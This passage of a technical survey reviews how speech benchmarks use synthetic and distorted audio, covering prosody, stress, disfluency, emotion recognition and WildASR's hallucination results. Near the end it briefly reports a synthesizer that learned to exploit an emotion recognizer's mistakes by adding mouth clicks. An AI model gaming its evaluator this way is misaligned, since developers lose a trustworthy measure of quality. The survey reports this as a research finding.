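If unusual delivery causes errors, a test needs to include some. In *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2022) measured how much of the range of human delivery a synthesizer covers. They trained FastSpeech 2 on audiobook recordings of 684 speakers and used it to generate ten hours of speech with the same speakers and texts as a set of real recordings.

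For each sentence they computed the average pitch, energy and speaking rate. They then compared the human and synthetic values using the Wasserstein distance. In effect, this sorts each set from lowest to highest, pairs the values in order and combines the squared gaps into one number. Zero means the two sets have the same distribution of values. This measure detects a synthesizer that always speaks at a medium pace, which a comparison of averages would miss.

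The synthetic speaking rates varied less than the human ones. Synthetic pitch clustered around two values, while human pitch had a single broad peak, and the whole energy distribution was shifted. The team improved the synthesizer by giving it target values for each sentence from the speaker's own range, then added simulated noise and room echo. As an overall check, they trained a recognizer on each version and tested it on human speech.

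| Training speech | Pitch distance | Energy distance | Rate distance | WER on human speech, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original synthesizer | 0.57 | 1.97 | 0.21 | 48.6 |
| With target values for each sentence | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 47.2 |
| With added noise and echo | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 44.0 |
| Recordings | – | – | – | 13.3 |

The pitch and energy distances fell almost to zero, but the recognizer barely improved. Sentence averages evidently miss most of what separates synthetic from recorded speech, including which word a speaker emphasizes and how carelessly they pronounce it. FastSpeech 2 is also an old system, and newer ones that draw speech tokens at random may produce more varied speech. The same team's later score, *TTSDS* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2024), includes prosody as one factor. Across 35 synthesizers from 2008 to 2024, it correlates strongly with listeners' ratings.

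In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) played single clips to 135 American listeners and asked whether each came from a person or a machine. The share of "human" answers is called the human fooling rate. Recordings of conversational speech by professional voice actors scored 70.7 percent, which is the rate a synthesizer has to match. Two commercial systems scored about the same, PlayHT at 71.5 percent and ElevenLabs at 69.9. Five open-source systems scored between 31 and 50 percent.

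Ordinary quality ratings did not reveal this gap. Listeners rated XTTS, an open-source system, slightly above the human recordings for quality, but judged it to be human only 42 percent of the time. In a follow-up with 15 listeners, Varadhan and colleagues asked what made a voice sound like a machine. For open-source systems, the most common answer was a digital-sounding voice (36 percent of judgments), followed by two prosodic problems, unnatural pauses (23 percent) and flat delivery (21 percent). For commercial systems, listeners cited unnatural pauses in 7 percent of judgments and flat delivery in 5 percent, close to the rates for real people.

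A test builder who picks a free synthesizer may be adding odd pauses to every question. A commercial voice avoids that, but sounding human in one clip at a time is a fairly easy standard. A voice could pass as human on each of a thousand questions while asking them all in the same pleasant, even manner, which would cover only a small part of the range of ways a thousand people would ask them.

### When stress changes the meaning

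A recognizer can get every word right and still lose part of the message. Take the sentence "I didn't say she stole the money." With the stress on "I", somebody else said it. With the stress on "she", the thief was another person, and with the stress on "money", she stole something else. The transcript is identical in all three cases, so WER cannot register the difference. (Emotion is another thing that prosody can convey without changing a word.)

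*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) is a benchmark built from sentences like this. A professional actor recorded 101 sentences in a studio, each with two or three stress patterns, making 218 recordings. The model is given one recording and chooses between two possible meanings, so guessing scores 50 percent. Because the speaker and words stay the same while the stress changes, the benchmark tests a controlled change in recorded speech.

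A second set, StressPresso, has 202 recordings from the existing Expresso collection. Its four speakers make the voices more varied, but the correct answers are less certain because annotators inferred each speaker's meaning from the recording. People answered 100 questions from each set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Listener or system | StressTest | StressPresso |
|---|---|---|
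| People | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| StresSLM | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Stress detector plus GPT-4o | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o audio | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.2 | 51.4 |

Four other speech-language models were also close to guessing. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Gemini's problem was detecting the stress. When Yosha and colleagues told it which words the actor had stressed, its score on StressTest rose from 77.5 to 97.2 percent. Without that help, it found three-quarters of the stressed words, but only 36 percent of the words it picked were stressed.

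The cascade in the third row did better because it included a stress detector. The detector, WhiStress (*WHISTRESS*, 2025), builds on Whisper and marks the stressed words in the transcript before the cascade passes it to GPT-4o. Its success means that Whisper's internal representation of the sound preserves stress, even though an ordinary Whisper transcript omits it.

StresSLM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio, and all the stress examples it was trained on were synthetic. GPT-4o wrote 1,100 ambiguous sentences, and OpenAI's text-to-speech service turned them into 4,400 clips, with asterisks in the text marking the words to stress. The training carried over to human voices, raising the model's score from 53 to 86 percent on the actor's recordings and by slightly more on the four Expresso speakers.

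On Expresso recordings that had not been selected for ambiguous meaning, only about half of the words that StresSLM marked as stressed were actually stressed, compared with 89 percent on an actor's recordings. Studio performers who know that stress matters probably make it clearer than people do in ordinary conversation.

The synthetic clips were unreliable. WhiStress confirmed the intended stress in only 1,311 of the 4,400. When people listened to 20 clips that had failed this check, they chose the intended meaning 63 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for 20 clips that had passed. Such clips can still be used for training, and StresSLM was trained on all 4,400 before a final round on the confirmed ones. But they are unsuitable for tests, because a model that correctly identifies a misplaced stress is marked wrong. People therefore have to listen to synthetic clips before they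 are used to test stress.

### Hesitant questions

Stress is something speakers add on purpose. Hesitation is mostly an accident, and a good listener ignores it. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, tested whether 22 speech-language models can do the same. They took 2,300 factual questions, voiced them with the synthesizer CosyVoice and altered each in nine ways. Three of the changes added white noise, music or other talkers. The other six imitated disfluent speech:

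- Repetition doubles a syllable or word ("the ca-ca-capital").
- Fillers add "um" or "you know".
- A pause is a silence cut into the finished audio.
- A correction asks a different question first and then takes it back.
- A "reback" follows the question with irrelevant talk and then refers back to it.
- A restart puts the irrelevant talk first, then "let's start over" and the question.

The score is a model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the fluent ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The table covers 21 open models and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o.

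| Change | Average of 21 models | Lowest | Highest | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fillers | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Pause | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Correction | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reback | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Restart | 0.46 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Fillers and pauses lowered accuracy modestly and repeated syllables lowered it more, roughly the order Wormald and Harrington found in conversation. Since the question stayed the same, the added hesitation must have caused the loss. Even the cascade lost 17 percent of its accuracy with repetition, though corrections and restarts hardly affected it.

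The restart average obscures an odd split among the models. Fourteen kept less than 30 percent of their accuracy, while the other seven kept at least 87 percent. The lower group includes Qwen3-Omni, one of the strongest models on fluent questions. Most models did well when similar irrelevant talk came after the question instead of before it. The fourteen seem to have either answered the opening remarks or failed to process the audio as far as the question. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to weak handling of long inputs. That seems right, but it would mean the restart score has little to do with fluency.

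They also report that models do much worse than people, averaging 0.82 against 0.97 over all nine changes, but the two figures aren't comparable. The models had to answer the questions, whereas the human figure comes from annotators who rated whether they could make out what the speaker meant. Nobody measured how many of the questions people would get right. The cascade's average of 0.95 is a fairer comparison because it answered the same questions under the same scoring, and most of the models fall well short of it.

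Their finding that disfluency is harder than noise is weaker still, since it depends on how loud they made the noise.

The bigger limitation of this benchmark is that it contains no real hesitations. Liu and colleagues want to know how well models serve people with Parkinson's disease or after a stroke, but they tested a fluent synthetic voice reading text with the stumbles written in. People slow down before saying "um", and Goldwater and colleagues found that this slowing makes the nearby words easier to recognize. Inserting a silence into finished audio doesn't reproduce the slowing. People with a speech disorder may also slur the words between the stumbles, which would make them harder to understand than the benchmark's voices. The scores could therefore underestimate how well models handle ordinary hesitation and overestimate how well they handle patients' speech. Audio MultiChallenge,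 by Gosai and colleagues, instead takes its self-corrections from conversations in which people really changed their minds.

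## Emotion recognition on human and synthetic voices

Emotion, like word stress, can change what a sentence means without changing its words. An emotion recognizer is a program that labels a speech clip with one emotion from a fixed list. Developers use these programs to grade TTS systems, and sometimes to train them. If a developer asks for an angry voice and the recognizer labels the clip "angry", the clip passes. This only works if a recognizer trained on human speech can also recognize emotion in synthetic speech. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Emotion2vec, a widely used open-source recognizer, mostly cannot do this.

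### The same sentences in human and synthetic voices

The human speech came from four collections of acted emotion. In TESS, two women say "Say the word ..." with a different last word each time, in seven emotions. CREMA-D has 91 actors speaking 12 fixed sentences, and RAVDESS has 24 actors who also speak fixed, neutral sentences. IEMOCAP consists of dialogues performed by ten actors. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the collections whose words broadly match the tone of voice.

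To make synthetic versions, Ge and colleagues transcribed recordings with Whisper and had four systems speak the transcripts with a chosen emotion. CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2 are TTS systems, while Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice are speech-language models that answer aloud. The speech-language models' first replies were too flat, so the team asked them to repeat the answer in, for example, a clearly angry tone, and used the second or third attempt. Four graduate students from the research group then listened to the clips and removed those without a clear emotion.

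In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned one copy of Emotion2vec on human speech and another on synthetic speech. The table shows the percentage of clips each copy labeled correctly.

| Training speech | IEMOCAP, recorded | RAVDESS, recorded | TESS, recorded | IEMOCAP, synthetic | TESS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 71.28 | 77.88 | 99.64 | 49.58 | 15.31 |
| Synthetic | 55.67 | 22.12 | 15.00 | 89.20 | 91.84 |

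On TESS, each copy did very well on the kind of speech it had trained on and close to chance (14 percent for seven emotions) on the other kind. The scores for individual emotions are consistent with test sets of 280 recorded and 196 synthetic clips, so the copy trained on human speech made only one mistake on the recordings. It got 30 of the synthetic clips right, 29 of them angry or fearful, and missed every happy, neutral, sad and disgusted one. The copy trained on synthetic speech got all 40 neutral recordings right but only two of the other 240, which suggests it labelled almost everything neutral.

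The 99.64 percent score is due in large part to TESS itself. The collection has only two speakers, so the model had almost certainly heard both in training. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this effect by training seven published emotion recognizers twice, once with the test speakers in the training data and once without them. Leaving them out lowered scores by 6.9 to 63.1 points, all on human speech. Their study did not include TESS or Emotion2vec. The model most like Emotion2vec, which also builds on a pretrained speech model, lost 7 to 26 points. Unfamiliar voices could therefore explain part of the 84-point drop on TESS, though probably not most of it. The 22-point drop on IEMOCAP, which has more speakers and more varied sentences, is a better guide to what a developer should expect.

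### Four explanations

Ge and colleagues considered four explanations for the drop. The first was that the synthesizers had expressed the emotions poorly. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote 3,028 sentences and the two TTS systems spoke them. Emotion2vec did poorly on these clips, even after the annotators had removed the unconvincing ones.

But that check was lenient, because the annotators knew the intended emotion and only had to say whether the clip expressed it. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) asked 40 listeners to identify the emotion themselves. The listeners were right for 71 percent of human recordings, but for only 62, 58 and 39 percent of clips from three TTS systems. Many of the synthetic clips had words that contradicted the tone, which may have misled the listeners. Even so,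 some of the clips that Emotion2vec fails on are probably hard for people too.

The second possible explanation was that Emotion2vec was trained on few examples of disgust, fear or surprise. Apart from neutral clips, its errors on CosyVoice 2 were mainly on those three emotions. But on IndexTTS 2 and the two speech-language models, accuracy also dropped for happy, angry and sad clips, which were common in Emotion2vec's training data.

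Next, the team tested whether the sentences caused the failure, since GPT-4o writes differently from the people who prepared the recorded collections. They synthesized the TESS sentences instead, and Emotion2vec still failed. The recorded and synthetic clips shared the same text only from this test onward.

The experiment with the two fine-tuned copies tested the remaining explanation, the sound itself. Training on synthetic speech raised accuracy on synthetic TESS from 15 to 92 percent, so the clips do contain patterns that go with each emotion, but these differ from the patterns Emotion2vec learns from human speech.

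### Which stage of synthesis causes the drop

Like TTSonic, CosyVoice 2 works in three stages: a language model chooses speech tokens, a second network makes the spectrogram, and a vocoder makes the sound. Ge and colleagues tested each stage on TESS by giving it the correct input, taken from the original recording. In this test, emotion2vec was less accurate on the recordings than it was after fine-tuning on TESS.

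| Version of the TESS clips | Emotion2vec accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 83.93 |
| Correct spectrogram, vocoder only | 82.43 |
| Correct tokens, then the later stages | 84.07 |
| Tokens generated from the text | 34.57 |
| Tokens generated from the text, unclear clips removed | about 50 |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy appears when the language model generates the tokens. In the last three rows, CosyVoice 2 was also given the original recording as the voice sample to imitate, so an unfamiliar speaker cannot be the main cause. With other samples, such as one from a different speaker, accuracy on speech generated from text fell further. IndexTTS 2 showed the same pattern.

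Ge and colleagues call this loss "speech token error", which implies that the tokens are wrong. But the tokens also set the timing and intonation, and there is more than one way to sound angry. A language model that produced a different but convincing delivery would also lose points in this test. About 15 of the 49 lost points were recovered after the annotators removed unclear clips. The rest could come from flaws in the sound or from a style of acting absent from Emotion2vec's training data, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

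The team also examined what information Emotion2vec contains by using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a larger model. The probes distinguished synthetic from human speech with 99.81 percent accuracy and identified the vocoder with 96.25 percent, but the emotion with only 59.86 percent. When the team plotted the clips, those from the same synthesizer tended to form clusters that mixed all the emotions.

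Emotion2vec encodes a clip's source very clearly, but this does not prove that the source causes the errors. Vocoders are also easy to identify, yet passing a recording through one lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The stage test is better evidence because it changes one part of the process and measures the effect on accuracy.

Training on both synthetic and recorded speech did not solve the problem. An emotion recognizer trained on the mixture scored 88 percent on synthetic TESS and 78 percent on CREMA-D recordings. On synthetic versions of CREMA-D, which it had not trained on, it scored 33 percent with familiar synthesizers and 49 percent with new ones. The team then tried adversarial training, which penalizes a model for keeping information about the source of a clip. This raised accuracy with familiar synthesizers from 33 percent to between 41 and 51, but with new ones it made little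 difference or lowered accuracy slightly. The team reports that the method failed, though these results are mixed. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a larger model trained on the same mixture, reached 69 percent with familiar synthesizers and 57 percent with new ones, against 82 percent on the recordings.

### Whether other models show the same gap

Ge and colleagues also tested C2SER, a newer open-source emotion recognizer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results do not support their claim that both "continue to exhibit a significant human-synthesis gap".

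| Model | IEMOCAP, recorded | IEMOCAP, synthetic | TESS, recorded | TESS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion2vec, trained on human speech | 71.28 | 49.58 | 99.64 | 15.31 |
| C2SER | 78.64 | 74.24 | 47.50 | 54.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.10 | 72.02 | 22.14 | 26.53 |

Gemini scored higher on the synthetic version of both sets, and C2SER scored higher on one of them. Only Emotion2vec, the one model the team had fine-tuned on these collections, lost accuracy on both.

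With this many clips, both of C2SER's differences and Gemini's difference on TESS could be due to chance. Gemini's seven-point advantage on synthetic IEMOCAP is less likely to be chance, but the synthetic set was easier because the annotators had removed unclear clips from it and not from the recordings. The scores for individual emotions also imply that about half of the synthetic clips were neutral, compared with a third of the recordings, which helps any model that tends to answer "neutral". These results therefore show a large gap only for Emotion2vec, not for emotion recognition in general.

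No exact replication seems to have appeared, but other groups have tested parts of the result. Corrêa and colleagues fine-tuned an emotion recognizer based on Emotion2vec on human recordings and ran it on their synthetic clips. It was right 46 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. That is well above chance but well below its usual accuracy on human speech, and listeners did not do much better on the same clips. The reverse result also has some support. *I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic speech to detect when a speaker's tone contradicts their words. The model had good accuracy on synthetic speech but performed nearly at chance on three collections of human speech, though a program had assigned the labels in two of these.

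### Models that go by the words

Gemini's score of 22 percent on the TESS recordings is close to chance. A model that judges emotion mainly from the words would score about this low on TESS, where the words don't indicate the emotion, and would do about equally well with human and synthetic voices.

Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two other speech-language models, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio. The two models averaged 73.3 percent on two collections in which the words usually reveal the emotion, but only 19.6 percent on TESS and CREMA-D, where actors say the same sentence in different emotions. Telling the models to ignore the words did not help. The collections differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence.

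Corrêa and colleagues tested the idea more directly by using clips in which the words and the voice often expressed different emotions. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and three TTS systems spoke each one in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. The researchers instructed four speech-language models to judge the emotion by tone alone. When the sentence named an emotion, the models answered with that emotion for 80 to 100 percent of the clips and matched the voice for only 25 to 29 percent. A model that ignored the voice would still match it for 25 percent, because the words and the voice agree in a quarter of the clips.

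Those clips were synthetic, so the voices may have expressed emotion too weakly, leading the models to rely on the words. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with LISTEN, a test built from human recordings. On neutrally worded sentences spoken with emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right emotion 35 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 percent from the audio alone and 20 percent when it also received a transcript. The transcript added no information about the emotion, but it apparently made the model more likely to answer "neutral".

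These models may still pick up the tone without using it. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six audio models a written claim that contradicted the voice, for example that a female speaker was male. On average, the models followed the text in 78 percent of cases. Yet a linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the data that reached Qwen2-Audio's language model. The probe did not cover emotion, so the same may not hold there.

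Newer models differ a lot in how much they use the voice. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) asked 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro questions about recordings, then replaced each recording with a synthetic reading of its transcript. They grouped emotion with other properties of a recording as a whole, such as the speaker and the scene. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3 percent with the original recordings and lost 27.7 points with the synthetic readings. The open models averaged 46.7 percent and lost 9.8 points, so most of them were getting much less from the voice. Further training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on these questions from 56.7 to 69.5 percent, mostly by improving its use of the recording.

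Peng and colleagues also found that on questions the words alone can usually answer, the synthetic readings changed average accuracy by only about a point. The readings were clear, with a WER of 1.4 percent against their source text, so this result does not cover mispronunciation. But it suggests that a synthetic voice can be adequate for testing whether a model understands the content of speech but useless for testing whether it understands tone. Audio MultiChallenge later tests whether models remember cues such as tone over a conversation.

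### Using emotion recognizers to grade TTS

A synthesizer can sound convincingly sad to people and still fail an automatic test. These tests also seem to be harsher on some synthesizers than on others, so they may rank them incorrectly. Ge and colleagues measured how often people and Emotion2vec recognized the intended emotion in each synthesizer's speech, and found no strong positive relationship between the two rates. Similarly, Corrêa and colleagues' emotion recognizer was right about half the time for each of three TTS systems, although listeners found one of them, StyleTTS 2, far less convincing than the others.

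Emotion2vec also often misclassified emotion in OpenAI's voices. On TESS sentences, it identified the intended emotion in 46 percent of clips from GPT-4o mini TTS and 64 percent from GPT-4o Audio, even though annotators had confirmed the emotion in every clip.

*Style Amnesia* (2025) reports a more favorable result for speech from spoken language models. Emotion labels from a large version of Emotion2vec agreed moderately well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.476 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is similar to how well people agree with each other in common emotion datasets. Automatic emotion grades can therefore be useful for some synthetic speech, but they need to be checked against listeners' judgments for each new synthesizer.

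Many developers measure how similar a synthetic clip is to a human reference clip instead of labeling its emotion. They convert both clips into lists of numbers with Emotion2vec and calculate how close the lists are. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin et al., 2026) showed that this score can fail even on human recordings. The test compared a reference clip with two others by the same speaker, one with the same emotion but different words and one with the same words but a different emotion. On CREMA-D, the score was higher for the clip with the same emotion only 3.4 percent of the time, because it was measuring the words. On synthetic clips, fine-tuned versions of Emotion2vec agreed with listeners' choices in 52 to 65 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

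A synthesizer trained against an emotion recognizer may learn to exploit the recognizer's mistakes. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned to raise its emotion score by producing mouth clicks and harsh consonants. The damage was modest in the paper's listening test. Compared with the original system, ratings for emotion rose from 3.27 to 3.65 out of 5, while naturalness hardly changed (3.65 to 3.61). When the researchers made the recognizer harder to fool and trained again, emotion rose to 3.78 and naturalness to 3.81.

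A more direct approach is to train the judge on listeners' choices. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, collected 2,974 comparisons in which people chose which of two synthetic clips was closer in emotion to a human recording. A judge trained on these comparisons agreed with the majority of listeners on 75.0 percent of new ones, compared with 65.5 percent for Emotion2vec and 60.6 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every test pair included a synthesizer absent from the judge's training data, so the improvement does not come only from familiarity with particular voices.

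## WildASR: recorded speech under controlled distortion

Stress, hesitation and emotion come from the speaker, but rooms, microphones and telephone lines also change the sound before it reaches a recognizer. WildASR, which Boson AI published in March 2026, measures how much these changes affect recognition. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that they distorted recordings of people by computer, applying one type of distortion at a time.

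WildASR covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It tests four dedicated recognizers (Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Nova 2 and Scribe V1) and three general models that accept audio (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen2-Audio). Other parts of the benchmark contain undistorted recordings of children, older adults and people with accents, as well as very short clips, cut-off clips and sentences that mix two languages. WildASR does not test competing voices or everyday background sound, which other tests cover.

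### How each distortion damages speech

The recordings to be distorted came from two sources. FLEURS consists of sentences read aloud, and the MagicData collections consist of spontaneous conversation. Tay and colleagues applied five kinds of distortion:

- **Reverberation** blurs speech with reflections from the walls. The simulated rooms had reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds.
- **Distance** weakens the sound that travels straight to the microphone, while the reflections stay about as loud. Short consonants suffer most. The team kept the room the same and put the speaker 4, 8 or 16 meters away.
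- **Telephone codecs** are the compression methods that phone networks use. Both versions in WildASR keep only 8,000 samples per second, which removes all frequencies above 4 kHz, including much of the difference between "s" and "f". G.711 is the standard for landlines and many internet calls. GSM, from older mobile phones, compresses the speech about five times as much.
- **Noise gaps** are bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. The team inserted three or five, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. The words themselves stay intact.
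- **Clipping** happens when speech is too loud for the recording equipment, which cuts off the peaks of the waveform. The team flattened the highest 40 percent of the values, which adds harsh frequencies that were not in the voice.

### Errors on distorted speech

The table gives average error rates for the seven recognizers, in percent. The Japanese figures are character error rates, which use the WER formula but count characters, because Japanese is written without spaces between words. The second column gives the median recognizer's error rate on read English, calculated from each model's results.

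| Distortion | English, read | English, read (median) | English, conversation | Japanese, read | Japanese, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 3.6 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| Distance | 15.8 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Telephone, G.711 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 20.5 | 6.7 | 29.1 |
| Telephone, GSM | 5.2 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Noise gaps | 6.7 | 5.5 | 87.6 | 10.0 | 138.7 |
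| Clipping | 15.6 | 8.5 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 52.0 |

On read English, a single bad result often raises the average error rate. Nova 2 got 71 percent of words wrong on distant speech, while the other six recognizers got between 5 and 9 percent wrong. Nova 2 also accounts for most of the average increase from reverberation and clipping. With G.711, Qwen2-Audio got 48 percent of words wrong, and no other recognizer exceeded 7 percent. The typical recognizer handled distorted read English fairly well, with its error rate rising by about five percentage points at worst.

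The outliers also changed with the language. On distant read speech, Nova 2 had an error rate of 19.5 percent in Japanese, far below its English rate, while Qwen2-Audio's error rate was 8.9 percent in English but 57.0 percent in Korean. Testing a recognizer only in English could therefore miss a serious failure in another language.

Other studies have also found that distortion raises word error rates, but they differ on the effect of telephone audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, ran two NVIDIA recognizers on WildASR's read English recordings. The WER was 7 to 8 percent on the undistorted recordings, 7 to 9 percent on the telephone versions, and 12 to 18 percent with each of the other distortions. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of British-accented speech for financial assistants, newer recognizers averaged 6.0 percent on clean speech,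 9.8 percent with reverberation, 12.9 percent over the telephone, and 28.6 percent with several distortions combined. WildASR applies only one distortion at a time, so it doesn't measure their combined effect on a real call. τ-Voice tests telephone conditions as part of a whole customer-service conversation.

Simulated rooms may also differ from real ones. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, checked this by recording 15 people in an echo-free chamber and adding the acoustics of one office, once from measurements and once from a simulation. Across 15 leading recognizers, WER averaged 29.0 percent with the measured acoustics and 27.7 percent with the simulated ones. Their simulator models low-frequency sound as waves, while WildASR's simpler method calculates only reflections, so the agreement supports WildASR's room tests indirectly.

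### Why noise gaps were so harmful in conversation

Noise gaps raised the average WER from 4.1 to 6.7 percent on read English, but from 19.9 to 87.6 percent on conversational English. Tay and colleagues suggest that distortion generally harms accuracy more on conversation because spontaneous speech varies more. Another likely reason is that the conversational clips are shorter. The clip counts and average durations reported by Tay and colleagues and by Sayed and colleagues together imply that the English set has 647 read sentences averaging ten seconds and 300 conversational clips averaging about two. The gaps added 0.6 to 2 seconds of noise, so a conversational clip could end up half noise.

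Earlier work on Whisper makes this explanation more plausible. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added non-speech sounds before or after recordings that averaged ten seconds. Whisper produced repeated phrases or known hallucinations in 0.3 percent of cases with one added second, and in 44.5 percent with thirty. When the audio contained no speech, Whisper output text for 52 percent of one-second clips and 12 percent of ten-second clips. Very short clips in themselves seem to raise the risk of hallucination, at least for Whisper.

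In a later experiment, the added sounds raised Whisper's WER to 104.8 percent. A program that detected and removed the stretches without speech lowered it to 8.0 percent. Whisper could evidently transcribe the words, and most of the errors were text it produced for the other sounds. A voice assistant with such a filter might avoid many of these errors, though the filter might miss gaps as short as those in WildASR.

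Short transcripts also make WER very sensitive to extra text. In one WildASR clip, the speaker says "so Putin took the". A model transcribed these words correctly, then added 16 words that nobody said, beginning with "measure of the West". The correct transcript has only four words, so the 16 insertions produce a WER of 400 percent.

A few such outputs can dominate an average. The English conversational set has 1,200 clips with noise gaps, because each recording appears in four versions. If each clip contains six words, the whole set has 7,200 words, and one output that repeats a phrase for 1,000 words adds 14 points to a recognizer's WER. The recognizers might therefore have transcribed most clips well and a minority very badly, despite the 87.6 percent error rate. At least one strong model also had a high error rate on conversation with noise gaps. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.2 percent over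 the four languages.

### Invented text on short and cut-off clips

Invented text is especially harmful in a voice assistant, which may act on a command that nobody gave. WildASR tests for it with two sets of undistorted speech. One contains clips of fewer than six words, such as "yeah" or "stop". The other contains longer recordings cut off in the middle of a sentence or word, as happens when an assistant stops recording before the user has finished.

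The table gives the English results. The "invented" columns show the hallucination error rate, the percentage of clips for which a language model judged that the recognizer had made up content.

| Recognizer | Short clips, WER | Short clips, invented | Cut-off clips, WER | Cut-off clips, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 12.4 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
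| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7 | 23.3 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Nova 2 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 35.4 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro tied for the lowest error rate on undistorted read English but had the highest on short clips. On cut-off clips, GPT-4o Transcribe had about three times the WER of most competitors, but its transcripts did not contain invented content much more often, which suggests that the invented passages were longer. Some failures are specific to general models. For example, when given a clip of someone saying "Yeah", one model output an apology for being unable to listen to audio files.

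Tay and colleagues suggest that short clips contain little sound for a recognizer to use, so it relies more on which words usually follow each other. They also point out that developers often remove very short clips from training data. Both explanations fit the results, but the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

The rates of invention are less certain than the word error rates because they depend on the judge and on how invention is defined. Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent text that was largely off-topic. They first flagged suspicious transcripts of read and accented speech, mostly those that shared no run of four words with the correct text. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts from one recognizer as an invention, and 8 of 116 from the other. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in short sentences. WildASR's measure also includes small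 changes that reverse the meaning, such as "can" becoming "can't", so its higher rates partly reflect a broader definition.

Human annotators provide a better check. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), they listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any transcribed words that matched nothing in the sound. Recognizers invented text at an average rate of 31 percent, much higher than in normal use, because the researchers had chosen clips on which seven recognizers disagreed. But the audio was undistorted, so recognizers also invent text on ordinary recordings. On average, ten stock phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55 percent of a recognizer's inventions.

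Two language models then compared Whisper's output with the correct transcripts to find the same inventions. GPT-4o mini found 63 percent of the affected clips, but only 30 percent of the clips it flagged were affected. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 36 percent, and half of the clips it flagged were affected. Both models are old, but their mistakes are a good reason to have people check a sample of any automatic count. WER is no substitute for counting inventions, since they also occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6 percent.

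### When a recognizer becomes unstable

An average error rate can hide a few very bad transcripts. Suppose two recognizers each get 10 percent of words wrong on a set of equally long clips. The first makes minor errors in every clip, getting one word in ten wrong. The second transcribes 85 percent of the clips perfectly but gets two-thirds of the words wrong in the rest, so its users occasionally get nonsense.

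Tay and colleagues therefore also report the 90th percentile, the WER that the worst tenth of clips exceed. It is 10 percent for the first recognizer in this example and 67 percent for the second. They plot this value against the strength of a distortion and look for the "elbow", the point where the curve begins to rise faster. They propose that beyond this point, an assistant should ask the user to repeat themselves instead of acting on the transcript.

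WildASR demonstrates the method with Qwen2-Audio and reverberation. As reverberation increased, the average error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile rose faster because the model did much worse on some sentences. This is a useful warning, but the elbow, where the slope changes, depends on which levels the tester tries. WildASR's main test has three reverberation times, each twice the last, so it can locate a threshold only roughly. The error rate may also become unacceptable for a bank or hospital well before the elbow.

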